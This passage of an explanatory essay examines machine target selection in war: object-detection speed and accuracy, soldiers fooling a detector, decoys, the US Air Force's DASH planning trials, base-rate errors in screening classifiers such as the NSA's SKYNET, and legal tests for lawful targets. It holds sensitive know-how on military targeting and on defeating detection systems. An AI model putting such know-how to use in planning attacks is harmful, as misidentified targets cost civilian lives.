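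Larger pictures take much longer to search. The number of boxes in a picture of n by m pixels grows in proportion to n<sup>2</sup>m<sup>2</sup> (Lampert, Blaschko and Hofmann, 2009, *Efficient Subwindow Search*), so doubling both the width and the height multiplies it by 16. The picture from the spotter's telescope, at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, contains about 36 trillion boxes, and the same program would take 14 months to test them. (The earlier count of 11.6 million included windows of only one size.) The sniper argument is right that a machine that tested every possible box would be useless.

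But a program can find the best box without testing all the others. In Lampert and colleagues' method, small features of the picture, such as a corner or a bit of texture, each add or subtract points as evidence for or against a truck, and a box's score is the total for the features inside it. The program starts with the set of all boxes and keeps splitting it, for instance into boxes whose right edge falls in the left half of the picture and boxes whose right edge falls in the right half. For each set, it calculates a ceiling that no box in the set can exceed. It adds up all the positive points in the largest area that any box in the set could cover and subtracts only the negative points that every box in the set must include. If the ceiling for one set is 12, and a box elsewhere scores 15, the program can ignore the whole set, even if it contains a billion boxes.

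The program finds the same box as an exhaustive search would, often after scoring fewer boxes or sets of boxes than the picture has pixels. Step 3 is therefore false, even for a machine that must always find the best-scoring box. But the program is only guaranteed to find the box that scores highest. If the scoring system mistakes drainpipes for launchers, that box may contain a drainpipe.

### From millions of windows to a few hundred boxes

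Most detectors test fewer boxes without such a guarantee. Older ones slid a window across the picture, as in the hillside example. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (Hosang, Benenson and colleagues, 2015) reports that this takes 10,000 to 100,000 windows per picture if the window has one size, and one to ten million if its size and shape vary. Some programs used a cascade, in which a quick, crude test discards the vast majority of windows, such as those showing only blank wall, and slower tests examine the rest.

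Another approach is to propose likely regions before trying to recognise anything. R-CNN, the detector introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), used a program that merges neighbouring patches of the picture into about 2,000 regions that might be objects. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, then converted each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, which a classifier used to label it. R-CNN was still very slow, because it ran the network separately on every region. And if the first program failed to propose a region containing a truck, the classifier could not detect that truck later.

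*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) removed most of the repeated work by processing the whole picture once and reusing the result. A small additional network moves over a grid of about 2,400 positions and scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each, or about 21,600 boxes in all. Only the best 300 go on to full classification, and choosing them takes about ten milliseconds. The additional network learns from examples where the detector should look. This partly answers the earlier reply that a sniper's perception contains years of training, because a machine can also be trained to narrow the field, at least for locating objects.

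*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) does away with separate proposals. Its detector, YOLO, divides the picture into a seven-by-seven grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all, in a single pass through one network.

Many recent detectors descend from DETR, which *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced. DETR uses a transformer, a kind of neural network in which information from any part of the picture can affect the interpretation of any other part. It also has a fixed number of "object queries", which work like blank forms. The network fills in all the forms at the same time, each with either a box, a label and a score or "no object". *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021) gives 100 as the usual number of forms and explains that they don't all describe the same truck because the program pairs each real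 object with only one form during training. RF-DETR, a descendant introduced in *RF-DETR* by Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), normally uses 300 forms.

| Detector | Boxes it classifies per picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| R-CNN (2013) | about 2,000 | more than 40 seconds |
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | 300 | 200 milliseconds |
| YOLO (2015) | 98 | 22 milliseconds |
| RF-DETR, medium size (2025) | 300 | 4.4 milliseconds |

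The times come from different computers, so better chips account for part of the improvement. But the number of boxes had already fallen from millions to hundreds by 2015, and faster chips did not cause that reduction.

These savings have a drawback, as they do for people. According to *MDETR* (2021), the number of queries effectively limits how many objects a detector can report at once. A detector with 300 queries can't report every person in a market crowd of 500, however clearly they appear. YOLO's original grid allowed only one label per cell, and Redmon and colleagues found that it struggled with groups of small objects, such as flocks of birds. It might also struggle with a rocket crew standing close together beside a truck.

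### Speed on the hillside

*GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a detector that takes 1.9 milliseconds per picture on a powerful desktop graphics card. The recent rivals in its main comparison took at most about 3.3 milliseconds on the same card. On a computer designed for cars, versions of GTR for detection and related tasks took between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds. Smaller machines are slower. In *Input Resolution Matters*, Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026) ran a small version of YOLO on an embedded board, the kind of compact computer that can go inside a robot or drone, and it took 26 to 30 milliseconds.

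These figures are for pictures that the detector handles at 640 by 640 pixels, far smaller than the one from the spotter's telescope. If software shrank the telescope picture to fit, a truck 40 pixels long and 20 high would become a smudge about six pixels by three. Cutting the picture into 35 overlapping tiles of that size would let the detector search it at full detail. At 26 milliseconds a tile, the embedded board would finish in about 0.9 seconds, and the desktop card with GTR would take about 0.07 seconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to load and cut up the picture. In the twenty minutes the spotter in the original story took to notice the truck, the board could have searched the whole picture more than 1,300 times.

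So the premise that a machine must evaluate every candidate slowly is false for detection. The spotter saves time by ignoring most of the town, including the water tank, while these networks process everything. GTR divides a picture of 640 by 640 pixels into 1,600 patches and puts every patch through the network. It saves time by processing the patches together in one calculation, which shares work across the whole picture, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

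Step 4 is the claim that a machine as selective as the sniper would take too long. Someone defending it might stress the word "selective" and argue that a detector may be quick only because it picks out the wrong things. That worry is reasonable, but it is about accuracy, so it needs different evidence from an argument about time.

### What a benchmark score means

Researchers usually compare detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. The standard score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher if it finds more of the marked objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more tightly around the objects. The version of GTR that takes 1.9 milliseconds scores 58.9, which doesn't mean that it finds 59% of trucks. The score rises to 76.8 if a box need only overlap the marked one by half, measured as the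 area they share divided by the total area they cover.

The same detector is much less accurate on small objects than its overall score suggests. It scores 76.0 on large objects and 42.4 on small ones, which COCO defines as those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. The spotter's truck covers 800 pixels, so it counts as small even in the full-size picture. At twice the distance it would cover 200. A stronger zoom restores the detail but takes in less of the town at once, much as a person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. Small objects are harder still to detect on cheap hardware. Robinson and colleagues report that the nano version of YOLOv11, the model on the embedded board, scores 37.1 overall and 17.3 on small objects.

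Robinson and colleagues also argue that designers have fitted their detectors too closely to COCO. They tested several on a second benchmark of 100 varied sets of pictures. A detector called D-FINE beat an older one, RT-DETR, by six points on COCO but by only one point on the 100 other sets. When boxes had to overlap the marked ones by only half, D-FINE was very slightly behind on those sets. Overall scores are also a poor guide for someone choosing a detector for distant trucks, because they can hide a serious weakness on small objects. The medium version of YOLOv11 and the smallest version of a rival called LW-DETR scored almost the same overall on the 100 sets, at 57.0 and 57.1, but on small objects YOLOv11 scored 7.3 and LW-DETR 31.2.

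Training can also introduce mistakes. Engineers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of its pictures, including some turned upside down. Robinson and colleagues avoid upside-down copies because a detector trained on them might mistake a reflection in a puddle for a person. Errors like this are hard to predict, and few human lookouts would make them.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, could let a soldier search for an unfamiliar target by typing a description instead of collecting thousands of photographs. Robinson and colleagues say that, without further training, such detectors do well on common things such as cars, trucks and pedestrians. They do poorly on categories and kinds of image that are rare in their training data, which could include a camouflaged launcher in an infrared picture. Further training on relevant examples helps, but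 it makes them worse at recognising things from a description alone.

They are also slower. After additional training on the 100 sets, the vision-language detector GroundingDINO scored 62.3 and took 310 milliseconds per picture, while the largest RF-DETR scored 63.3 and took about 16. At 310 milliseconds a tile, GroundingDINO would take 11 seconds to search the telescope picture, which is slow for missile defence but fast enough to find a truck parked outside a house. GroundingDINO dates from 2023, and the general-purpose models of 2026 may well handle unfamiliar images better.

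### Hiding, decoys and snow

None of those photographs shows an enemy trying to defeat the detector. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists small objects, partly hidden objects and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate deception, among the open problems. A rocket crew would try to create all three problems at once by keeping its distance, parking under an awning and disguising the truck.

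In a later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though a human sentry would probably have been curious about a moving box. It had learned what people look like when they walk, and the Marines needed only a few minutes to think of approaches it had not been trained on. The engineers could have added somersaults to the training pictures afterwards, but the Marines could then have tried something else.

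Decoys cause the opposite error. In 2022 Ukrainian forces set out wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russia had fired cruise missiles at them. A detector that labels such a copy "launcher" is working as designed, because the copy looks like one. But people fall for decoys too, so human searchers do better only when they notice another sign of a fake, such as a launcher that nobody ever visits.

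Weather and terrain can also change a scene enough to affect detection. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures describe early software, from before the war with Iran, so they do not settle how today's detectors compare with people. They also don't include the rate of false alarms, so we can't tell whether the soldiers were better at recognising tanks or just more willing to say "tank". The software's lower accuracy in snow is still a useful warning, because a force could get good results testing its software in summer and then have to fight in winter.

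The usual remedy is to train the detector on pictures from the place where troops will use it. But neural networks need large sets of labelled examples, and the Modern War Institute notes that these are often unavailable in tactical settings. An army may have only a handful of photographs of a new launcher, all taken from the front in good light. Robinson and colleagues found that starting from a network already trained on a huge general collection significantly improved accuracy on small sets of pictures. This reduces the number of examples an army needs, but somebody still has to obtain and correctly label them.

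How much these errors matter depends on how many harmless things the machine examines, which is the subject of the next section.

### Weapons that divide the task

Some weapons already in service leave the choice of target to a person and automate what follows. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a rifle sight called SMASH, which soldiers use mainly against small drones. The shooter finds a target through the sight and marks it. Software then tracks the target and calculates where the rifle must point to hit it. When the shooter squeezes the trigger, the sight delays the shot until the rifle is aligned.

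A sight like this corrects for trembling hands and moving targets but not for mistaken identity. If a soldier mistook a farmer's tool for a rifle, the sight would make the mistake more likely to kill. The human still searches and decides, while the machine takes over the part of shooting that people do worst. This way of dividing the task is missing from the sniper argument.

Russian and Ukrainian forces have used attack drones that divide the task in a similar way. A pilot steers the drone by video until a suitable vehicle comes into view, then marks it on the screen. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link during the final approach, software keeps the drone heading for the marked vehicle. Without it, the drone would usually miss or crash when the pilot lost the video.

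Following a marked vehicle is easier than finding one, because the software only needs to match each new picture to the previous one. Lundgren and Wood think following a target raises fewer worries than finding it, and their view fits this case well. But the pilot's decision can go out of date in the last few seconds. If the vehicle passes behind a bus, the software may start following the bus. If a child runs into the road after the link is lost, the pilot can neither see the child nor call off the attack.

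### Planning trials in Las Vegas

Speed has also been the main selling point for software that plans attacks. The US Air Force has tested such software since 2025 in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers watch military staff at work and build tools to help them, typically in about two weeks. The Air Force then measures how people perform with and without the tools, or compares the tools directly with people.

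*Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the first trial dealt with a function called "Perceived Actionable Entity". The name suggests deciding whether something sensors have detected is worth acting on, which is fairly close to target selection. The Air Force claimed that AI made this work seven times faster without increasing the number of mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

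DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, tested a later stage, in which staff and software were given targets and had to propose which aircraft and weapons should attack them. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said a plan might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He described the errors as subtle, and a reviewer who doesn't know the weapon well can easily miss that kind of error. He blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule and expected later versions to make fewer.

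The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true if the human plans also had faults, but the department's gives no accuracy figure for people. It reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take an officer five hours to read at one minute each.

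DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British staff. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute and accounted for factors such as risk, fuel, timing and routes. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

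The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. The 97% is for the best of the competing tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship, and put the staff under time pressure. Most of the staff knew mainly air operations, and one airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained.

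The company with the winning tool had also manually adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. A real headquarters might not have time for that when the situation changes every hour. Weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, entered the simulation only when organisers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

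Even with these caveats, the argument that machines are too slow does not hold. If experienced staff working on familiar problems had matched the software's 97%, they would still have taken many times as long. Producing many plans quickly is also useful, because a commander whose first plan fails will want another at once.

But neither DASH-2 nor DASH-3 tested whether software could identify who or what is a lawful target. In DASH-2, the task was to find the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified, and in DASH-3 the organisers supplied the problems. In the hillside example, this would be like telling the software that the flatbed truck carries a launcher and asking how to destroy it. If the truck were actually carrying drainpipes, the software could choose a suitable weapon, a safe route and enough fuel, and still send an aircraft to bomb the wrong target.

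Later trials have been more ambitious, but the Air Force has released less about their results. In May 2026 it combined tools from several developers in a two-week experiment called MASH. Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions, but analysis was still under way when *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported on the experiment in July. Organisers of the latest DASH trial changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*. That brings the exercise closer to the question of what troops may attack, but the account gives no figures for how accurately the crews or their software applied the new rules.

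## What happens when a good classifier screens millions of candidates?

A computer that can search a photograph in a fraction of a second can also search the records of a whole population, if an intelligence agency has collected them. The agency would use a classifier, a program that sorts each person into "target" or "not a target" from evidence such as phone calls and travel. When targets are rare, even a very accurate classifier flags more non-targets than targets, and so does an equally accurate human searcher.

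### Ten thousand wrong names

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, such as members of rocket crews. A classifier flags 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 95 targets, misses five, and flags 9,999 people who are not targets. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets, is only 0.9% (95 of 10,094).

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let b be the base rate, c the catch rate (the share of real targets that the classifier flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of everyone else that it flags). In a population of N people, the classifier flags c × b × N real targets and f × (1 − b) × N others. Dividing the real targets by the total makes N cancel:

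precision = cb ÷ (cb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. N cancels out, so the number of people screened does not affect precision. Precision is low because targets are rare. If 10,000 of the million people were targets instead of 100, the same classifier would have a precision of 49%.

People often overlook the base rate, even in medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in a group where 1% of the women have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, so only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. A commander who hears that a system catches 95% of targets may similarly assume that a flagged man is 95% likely to be a target.

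Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The classifier in the example classifies 99% of the million people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% of them correctly but find no targets.

To reach 90% precision while finding 95 targets, the classifier could raise only about ten or eleven false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 95,000. If the rate stayed at 1 in 100, finding all 100 targets would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, states the general condition that, for a required precision α, the number of false alarms must be no more than (1 − α) ÷ α times the number of real targets found.

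Some machines already have lower false-alarm rates than that. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about 1 in 300,000. In the worked example, that rate would produce about three false alarms and a precision of 97%, provided the system still caught 95% of the targets. (The false-alert rate can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.)

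But the cameras have an easier task. They compare faces with photographs of particular people, whereas a classifier looking for unknown members of a rocket crew must infer a person's role from their behaviour. A correct match also proves only that a person is on the list. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the London cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest.

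### Adding more checks

The obvious remedy is to check the flagged people again. It is easiest to see the effect by working with odds. Before any check, there is one real target for every 9,999 other people. A flag is 95 times as likely for a real target as for anyone else (95% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 95. A second check of the same quality multiplies them by 95 again if its errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person whom one check has wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other innocent person to fool the next. If the force keeps only people whom every check flags, the result is:

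| Checks | Real targets left | Others left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Three mediocre checks can therefore do what one very good check would do, at the price of missing 14 targets instead of five.

The improvement depends on the checks making independent errors, which is hard to achieve when they all use the same data. Suppose that 1,000 delivery drivers in the region visit the same places as the rocket crews and change phones as often. All three checks use phone records, so each flags every driver, although its overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. After three checks, the list contains 86 real targets and about 1,001 others, so precision is 8%. A fourth check of the same kind would lower precision slightly, because it would miss a few more real targets and still flag every driver. A camera that showed what was in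 the vans would be far more useful than another program that used the phone records.

AI models can share mistakes in this way even when different companies built them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

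Kohli estimates how many independent voters such a panel is worth with the formula k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise this above 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time.

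Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 91%. These tests used text, so the figures don't apply to phone records or video, but they are a reason to measure whether checks err independently before relying on it. A human reviewer could also serve as one of the checks, and a later section examines how independent that reviewer would be.

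### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers give each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score leads to a flag. Pollanen, a mathematician, considers a system that compares each person with 1,000 indicators, such as having visited a suspicious address, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, they match five on average, and the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Mistakes would be almost impossible if the system required 15 particular indicators, since the chance of matching them all is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but it flags people who match any 15.

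A higher threshold would protect more of them but would also miss more targets. Suppose that the city also has 100 real targets, who match 18 indicators on average, and that all the matches are independent:

| Matches needed | Real targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | about 31,800 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 79 | about 226 | 26% |
| 20 | 35 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

Real data are less favourable because matches tend to cluster. Someone who passes a suspicious address on the way to work will pass it every day. Pollanen roughly estimates that if a person's habits persist for about 30 days, a year of daily observations contains about as much information as six independent observations.

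The best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an analyst only reads their files, a low threshold may be sensible. In the original example, the classifier reduces a million people to 10,094 and misses only five of the 100 targets. At an hour per file, one analyst would need roughly five years to read those files, compared with more than 500 years for the whole population. The list can therefore be a great help to a search, but attacking the people on it would be disastrous because only 0.9% of them are targets.

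For attacks, a force would have to decide how much worse it is to kill an innocent person than to let a real target go. If killing an innocent person is nine times worse, attacking makes sense only when someone is more than 90% likely to be a target. Each person has to pass this test, so a list with 90% precision isn't enough. Such a list might contain 80 people who are almost certainly targets and 20 who each have only a 50% chance of being one, and the force should not attack those 20.

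### Measuring errors without knowing the targets

All these calculations depend on error rates that an armed force usually can't measure well. To measure the catch rate, it needs a representative group of known targets, but it only knows the ones it has already found, who may be more careless than the rest. To measure the false-alarm rate, it needs people it knows to be harmless. The base rate is often a guess. If the region in the example had ten targets instead of 100, the same classifier's precision would fall to 0.1%, and with 1,000 targets it would be nearly 9%.

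Investigating a random sample doesn't help much either. Among 10,000 people picked at random from the region, investigators should expect to find one real target, which is far too few to estimate how many the classifier misses. If they instead investigate a sample of flagged people and consult the phone records that led to the flags, they will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes. The error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system discussed in a later section, also depends on how the people who checked its output decided who was a militant.

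Police in London can learn of a false match quickly, because the person is standing in front of them and can show identity documents. This doesn't always settle the matter. The local news site South East Londoner reported that officers held one man for 30 minutes although he had shown them several documents. After an air strike, the evidence may be gone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites records in which American officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". As the blog emptywheel pointed out, an agency that never identifies the dead never learns which of them were journalists. If it then counts them as militants, its mistakes will make the classifier look more accurate.

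### SKYNET and the phones of Pakistan

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to screen much of Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers through a program called SKYNET, which The Intercept (2015) reported on using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Slides from June 2012, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe how the NSA started with phone identifiers for seven known couriers and looked for others with similar behaviour among about 55 million identifiers seen in Pakistan. It used 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones.

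The analysts trained a classifier on six of the couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh, leaving out each courier in turn. They also used 100,000 phones chosen at random, whose owners they assumed to be harmless. When they set the threshold so that the classifier missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. They then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

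In 2016 Ars Technica published an investigation that criticised the program. Two reports on it, Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, give the central calculation that a false positive rate of 0.18% among 55 million people would wrongly flag about 99,000. The lower rate would wrongly flag 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the classifier found half of them, about 0.5% of the people it flagged would have been couriers at the higher rate, and about 10% at the lower one. But nobody outside the agency knew how many couriers there were, and probably nobody inside it did either.

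Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that seven couriers were too few, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the classifier on the records it was trained on. According to the slides, the analysts left each courier out of training in turn, which addresses the second objection, at least for those seven. But the sample is still small. If a test on seven couriers finds four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The lower false-alarm rate, 0.008%, is also fragile because it is based on only eight phones out of 100,000. Ball later told SC Magazine that the algorithm itself was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

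The 99,000 figure is an estimate of how many phones the classifier would flag at one threshold. There is no evidence that the NSA applied that threshold to the whole population. The United States plainly did not attack everyone it could have flagged, since Popular Science puts the number of people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994. The slides concentrate on the phones with the highest scores. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas chance alone would have produced fewer than one. This suggests that the classifier had learned something, but it doesn't show whether the owners of those 21 phones were couriers or who owned the other 479.

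The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied being a member of al-Qaeda. A journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders may well travel and use a phone the way their couriers do, so another check on the same records could easily flag him again. The slides also show that Zaidan was already on an American watch list, but not why. An analyst might take his high score as confirmation of the earlier suspicion, even if both came from the same ambiguous behaviour.

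It is unclear whether SKYNET contributed to any drone strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Another set of slides, published by The Intercept the same day, lists the courier classifier as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the results. According to Just Security, SKYNET probably didn't choose targets alone and was more likely one of several sources of intelligence. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata" (records of calls and locations), but he didn't say that the records came from SKYNET.

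### What a sniper knows before looking

Bayes' rule applies equally to a human spotter with a telescope. The town below the hillside has 20,000 people, and two of them are the men with the launcher, so the base rate is one in 10,000, as in the worked example. If the spotter judged every resident separately, with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, he would wrongly pick out about 200 people.

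He avoids this because his orders are to look for a launcher on a truck. Suppose that 80 people are standing near the forty trucks in view, including the two he is looking for. If he judges only those 80, his precision rises to 71%. If he also learns from intelligence that the crew fires from the open ground to the east, where only ten people are near trucks, it rises to 96%. The orders and the intelligence improve his precision by raising the base rate among the people he judges, while his eyesight stays the same.

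Uniforms and a well-chosen position can make the task easier still. Suppose a sniper faces an enemy trench where nine out of ten people are combatants and the rest are medics or prisoners. Even if he recognised only 80% of the combatants and mistook 20% of the others for combatants, 97% of the people he picked out would be combatants. He would be a poor observer, but his precision would be far higher than that of the classifier that screens a million people.

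Part of a sniper's selectivity comes from his orders and his post. Programmers can give a machine much of the same help by having it search only the eastern ground, near trucks, at the hours when rockets are usually fired. The NSA's second set of slides describes a similar search, for unusual phones within one or two contacts of known suspects. A fair comparison would give the sniper and the machine the same context.

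Context helps less than these figures suggest, though, because the people who remain are harder to tell apart. A mechanic beside a truck looks more like a member of a rocket crew than a baker does. If the spotter's false-alarm rate among the 80 people near trucks were 10% instead of 1%, his precision would be 20%, not 71%. Narrowing the search also means he will miss any crew working somewhere else, on top of the targets that people overlook because targets are rare. Some context is also difficult to give a machine in advance. The Afghan police officers who recognised the dead man in the ditch as a local farmer had knowledge of the area that perhaps no one had written down.

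Estimates based on context can also be wrong. Suppose the soldiers in Kunar who mistook girls cutting grass for fighters believed that half the people who dug on that ridge were fighters. If what they saw was four times as likely for a fighter as for a villager, they would have been 80% sure. If only one in a hundred was a fighter, the correct probability would have been about 4%. A machine using the soldiers' estimate would also have calculated 80%.

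## Can a machine judge whether a target may be attacked?

Even if a machine correctly recognises a truck, a launcher and two men, attacking them may be illegal. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians, on soldiers who have surrendered and on people too badly hurt to fight. It also forbids attacking a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A machine can apply these rules fairly easily to a missile or a radar, but applying them to people is much harder because their legal status can depend on what they are doing at that moment. Lawyers disagree about how often such cases need human judgement, and about whether a machine may make legal judgements at all.

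### A radar, a truck and a person

An object is a lawful target, or "military objective", only if, at the time of the attack, it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage. Radars, missiles, tanks and warships usually contribute by their nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, considers them the least risky targets for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of one type of military submarine and is unlikely to be set off by a merchant ship.

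Most things in a town can be military objectives only for a time. A hotel can be one while troops are staying there, and so can a civilian truck while it is carrying soldiers to the front. If the crew of the flatbed truck below the hillside unload the launcher in the evening and give the truck back to a builder, a detector may find the same truck the next morning and label it correctly, but attacking it would probably be unlawful. It could still be a target if the crew were about to use it again, but showing that requires evidence of their intentions.

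Whether a person may be attacked can depend on their clothing, conduct or physical condition. In a war between states, a soldier in uniform is a lawful target almost anywhere, even when asleep. The law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing at troops, marking targets or delivering ammunition to the front line. Acts that look the same on camera can differ in law because of their purpose. According to the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is taking a direct part in hostilities if he steals them for the other side, but not if he steals them for personal gain.

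Even a perfect gun detector would not identify fighters. In a talk about *Army of None*, Scharre recalled constantly seeing men in the mountains of Afghanistan who were not Taliban but carried guns to protect their property from bandits.

A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being too badly hurt to fight. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise such people might leave no survivors, and so break the rule against denying quarter. The ICRC repeats this warning in a working paper (2026).

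Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics exaggerate how much insight into other minds the law requires. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that surrender depends on how a soldier acts, whatever he is thinking, so recognising it is much like recognising a uniform. A soldier who secretly wants to give up but keeps firing is still a target, while one who raises his hands is protected, even if his enemies suspect a trick.

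Scharre objects that an enemy who learned which signal a machine accepted as surrender could give the signal and keep advancing, while a human soldier might see through the ruse. Heller replies that fake surrenders have fooled people for centuries. A machine with no instinct for self-preservation could also wait until the enemy reached for his weapon.

Heller is right that the law relies heavily on outward signs, but a programmer can't reduce them to a short list. An unconscious soldier gives no signal, and the weapons thief's conduct is ambiguous unless we know whom he is stealing for. Heller accepts that some cases need human understanding. He discusses a scenario from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He agrees that a person would be better than a machine at recognising that the children are playing if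 the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the situation.

But Heller makes the soldier more realistic. He is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend die and is in the middle of a noisy battle. The boys are fifteen. Such a soldier may well shoot them, even though a rested person would have understood the scene. The example shows that people have an ability to understand a scene that machines may lack, but that they can lose it in battle, when they most need it.

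### How much doubt is too much?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The same presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses. The treaty doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Sari finds that countries have given very different answers:

- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful.
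- Norway requires it to be more likely than not.
- The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial".
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith, and rules out speculation.

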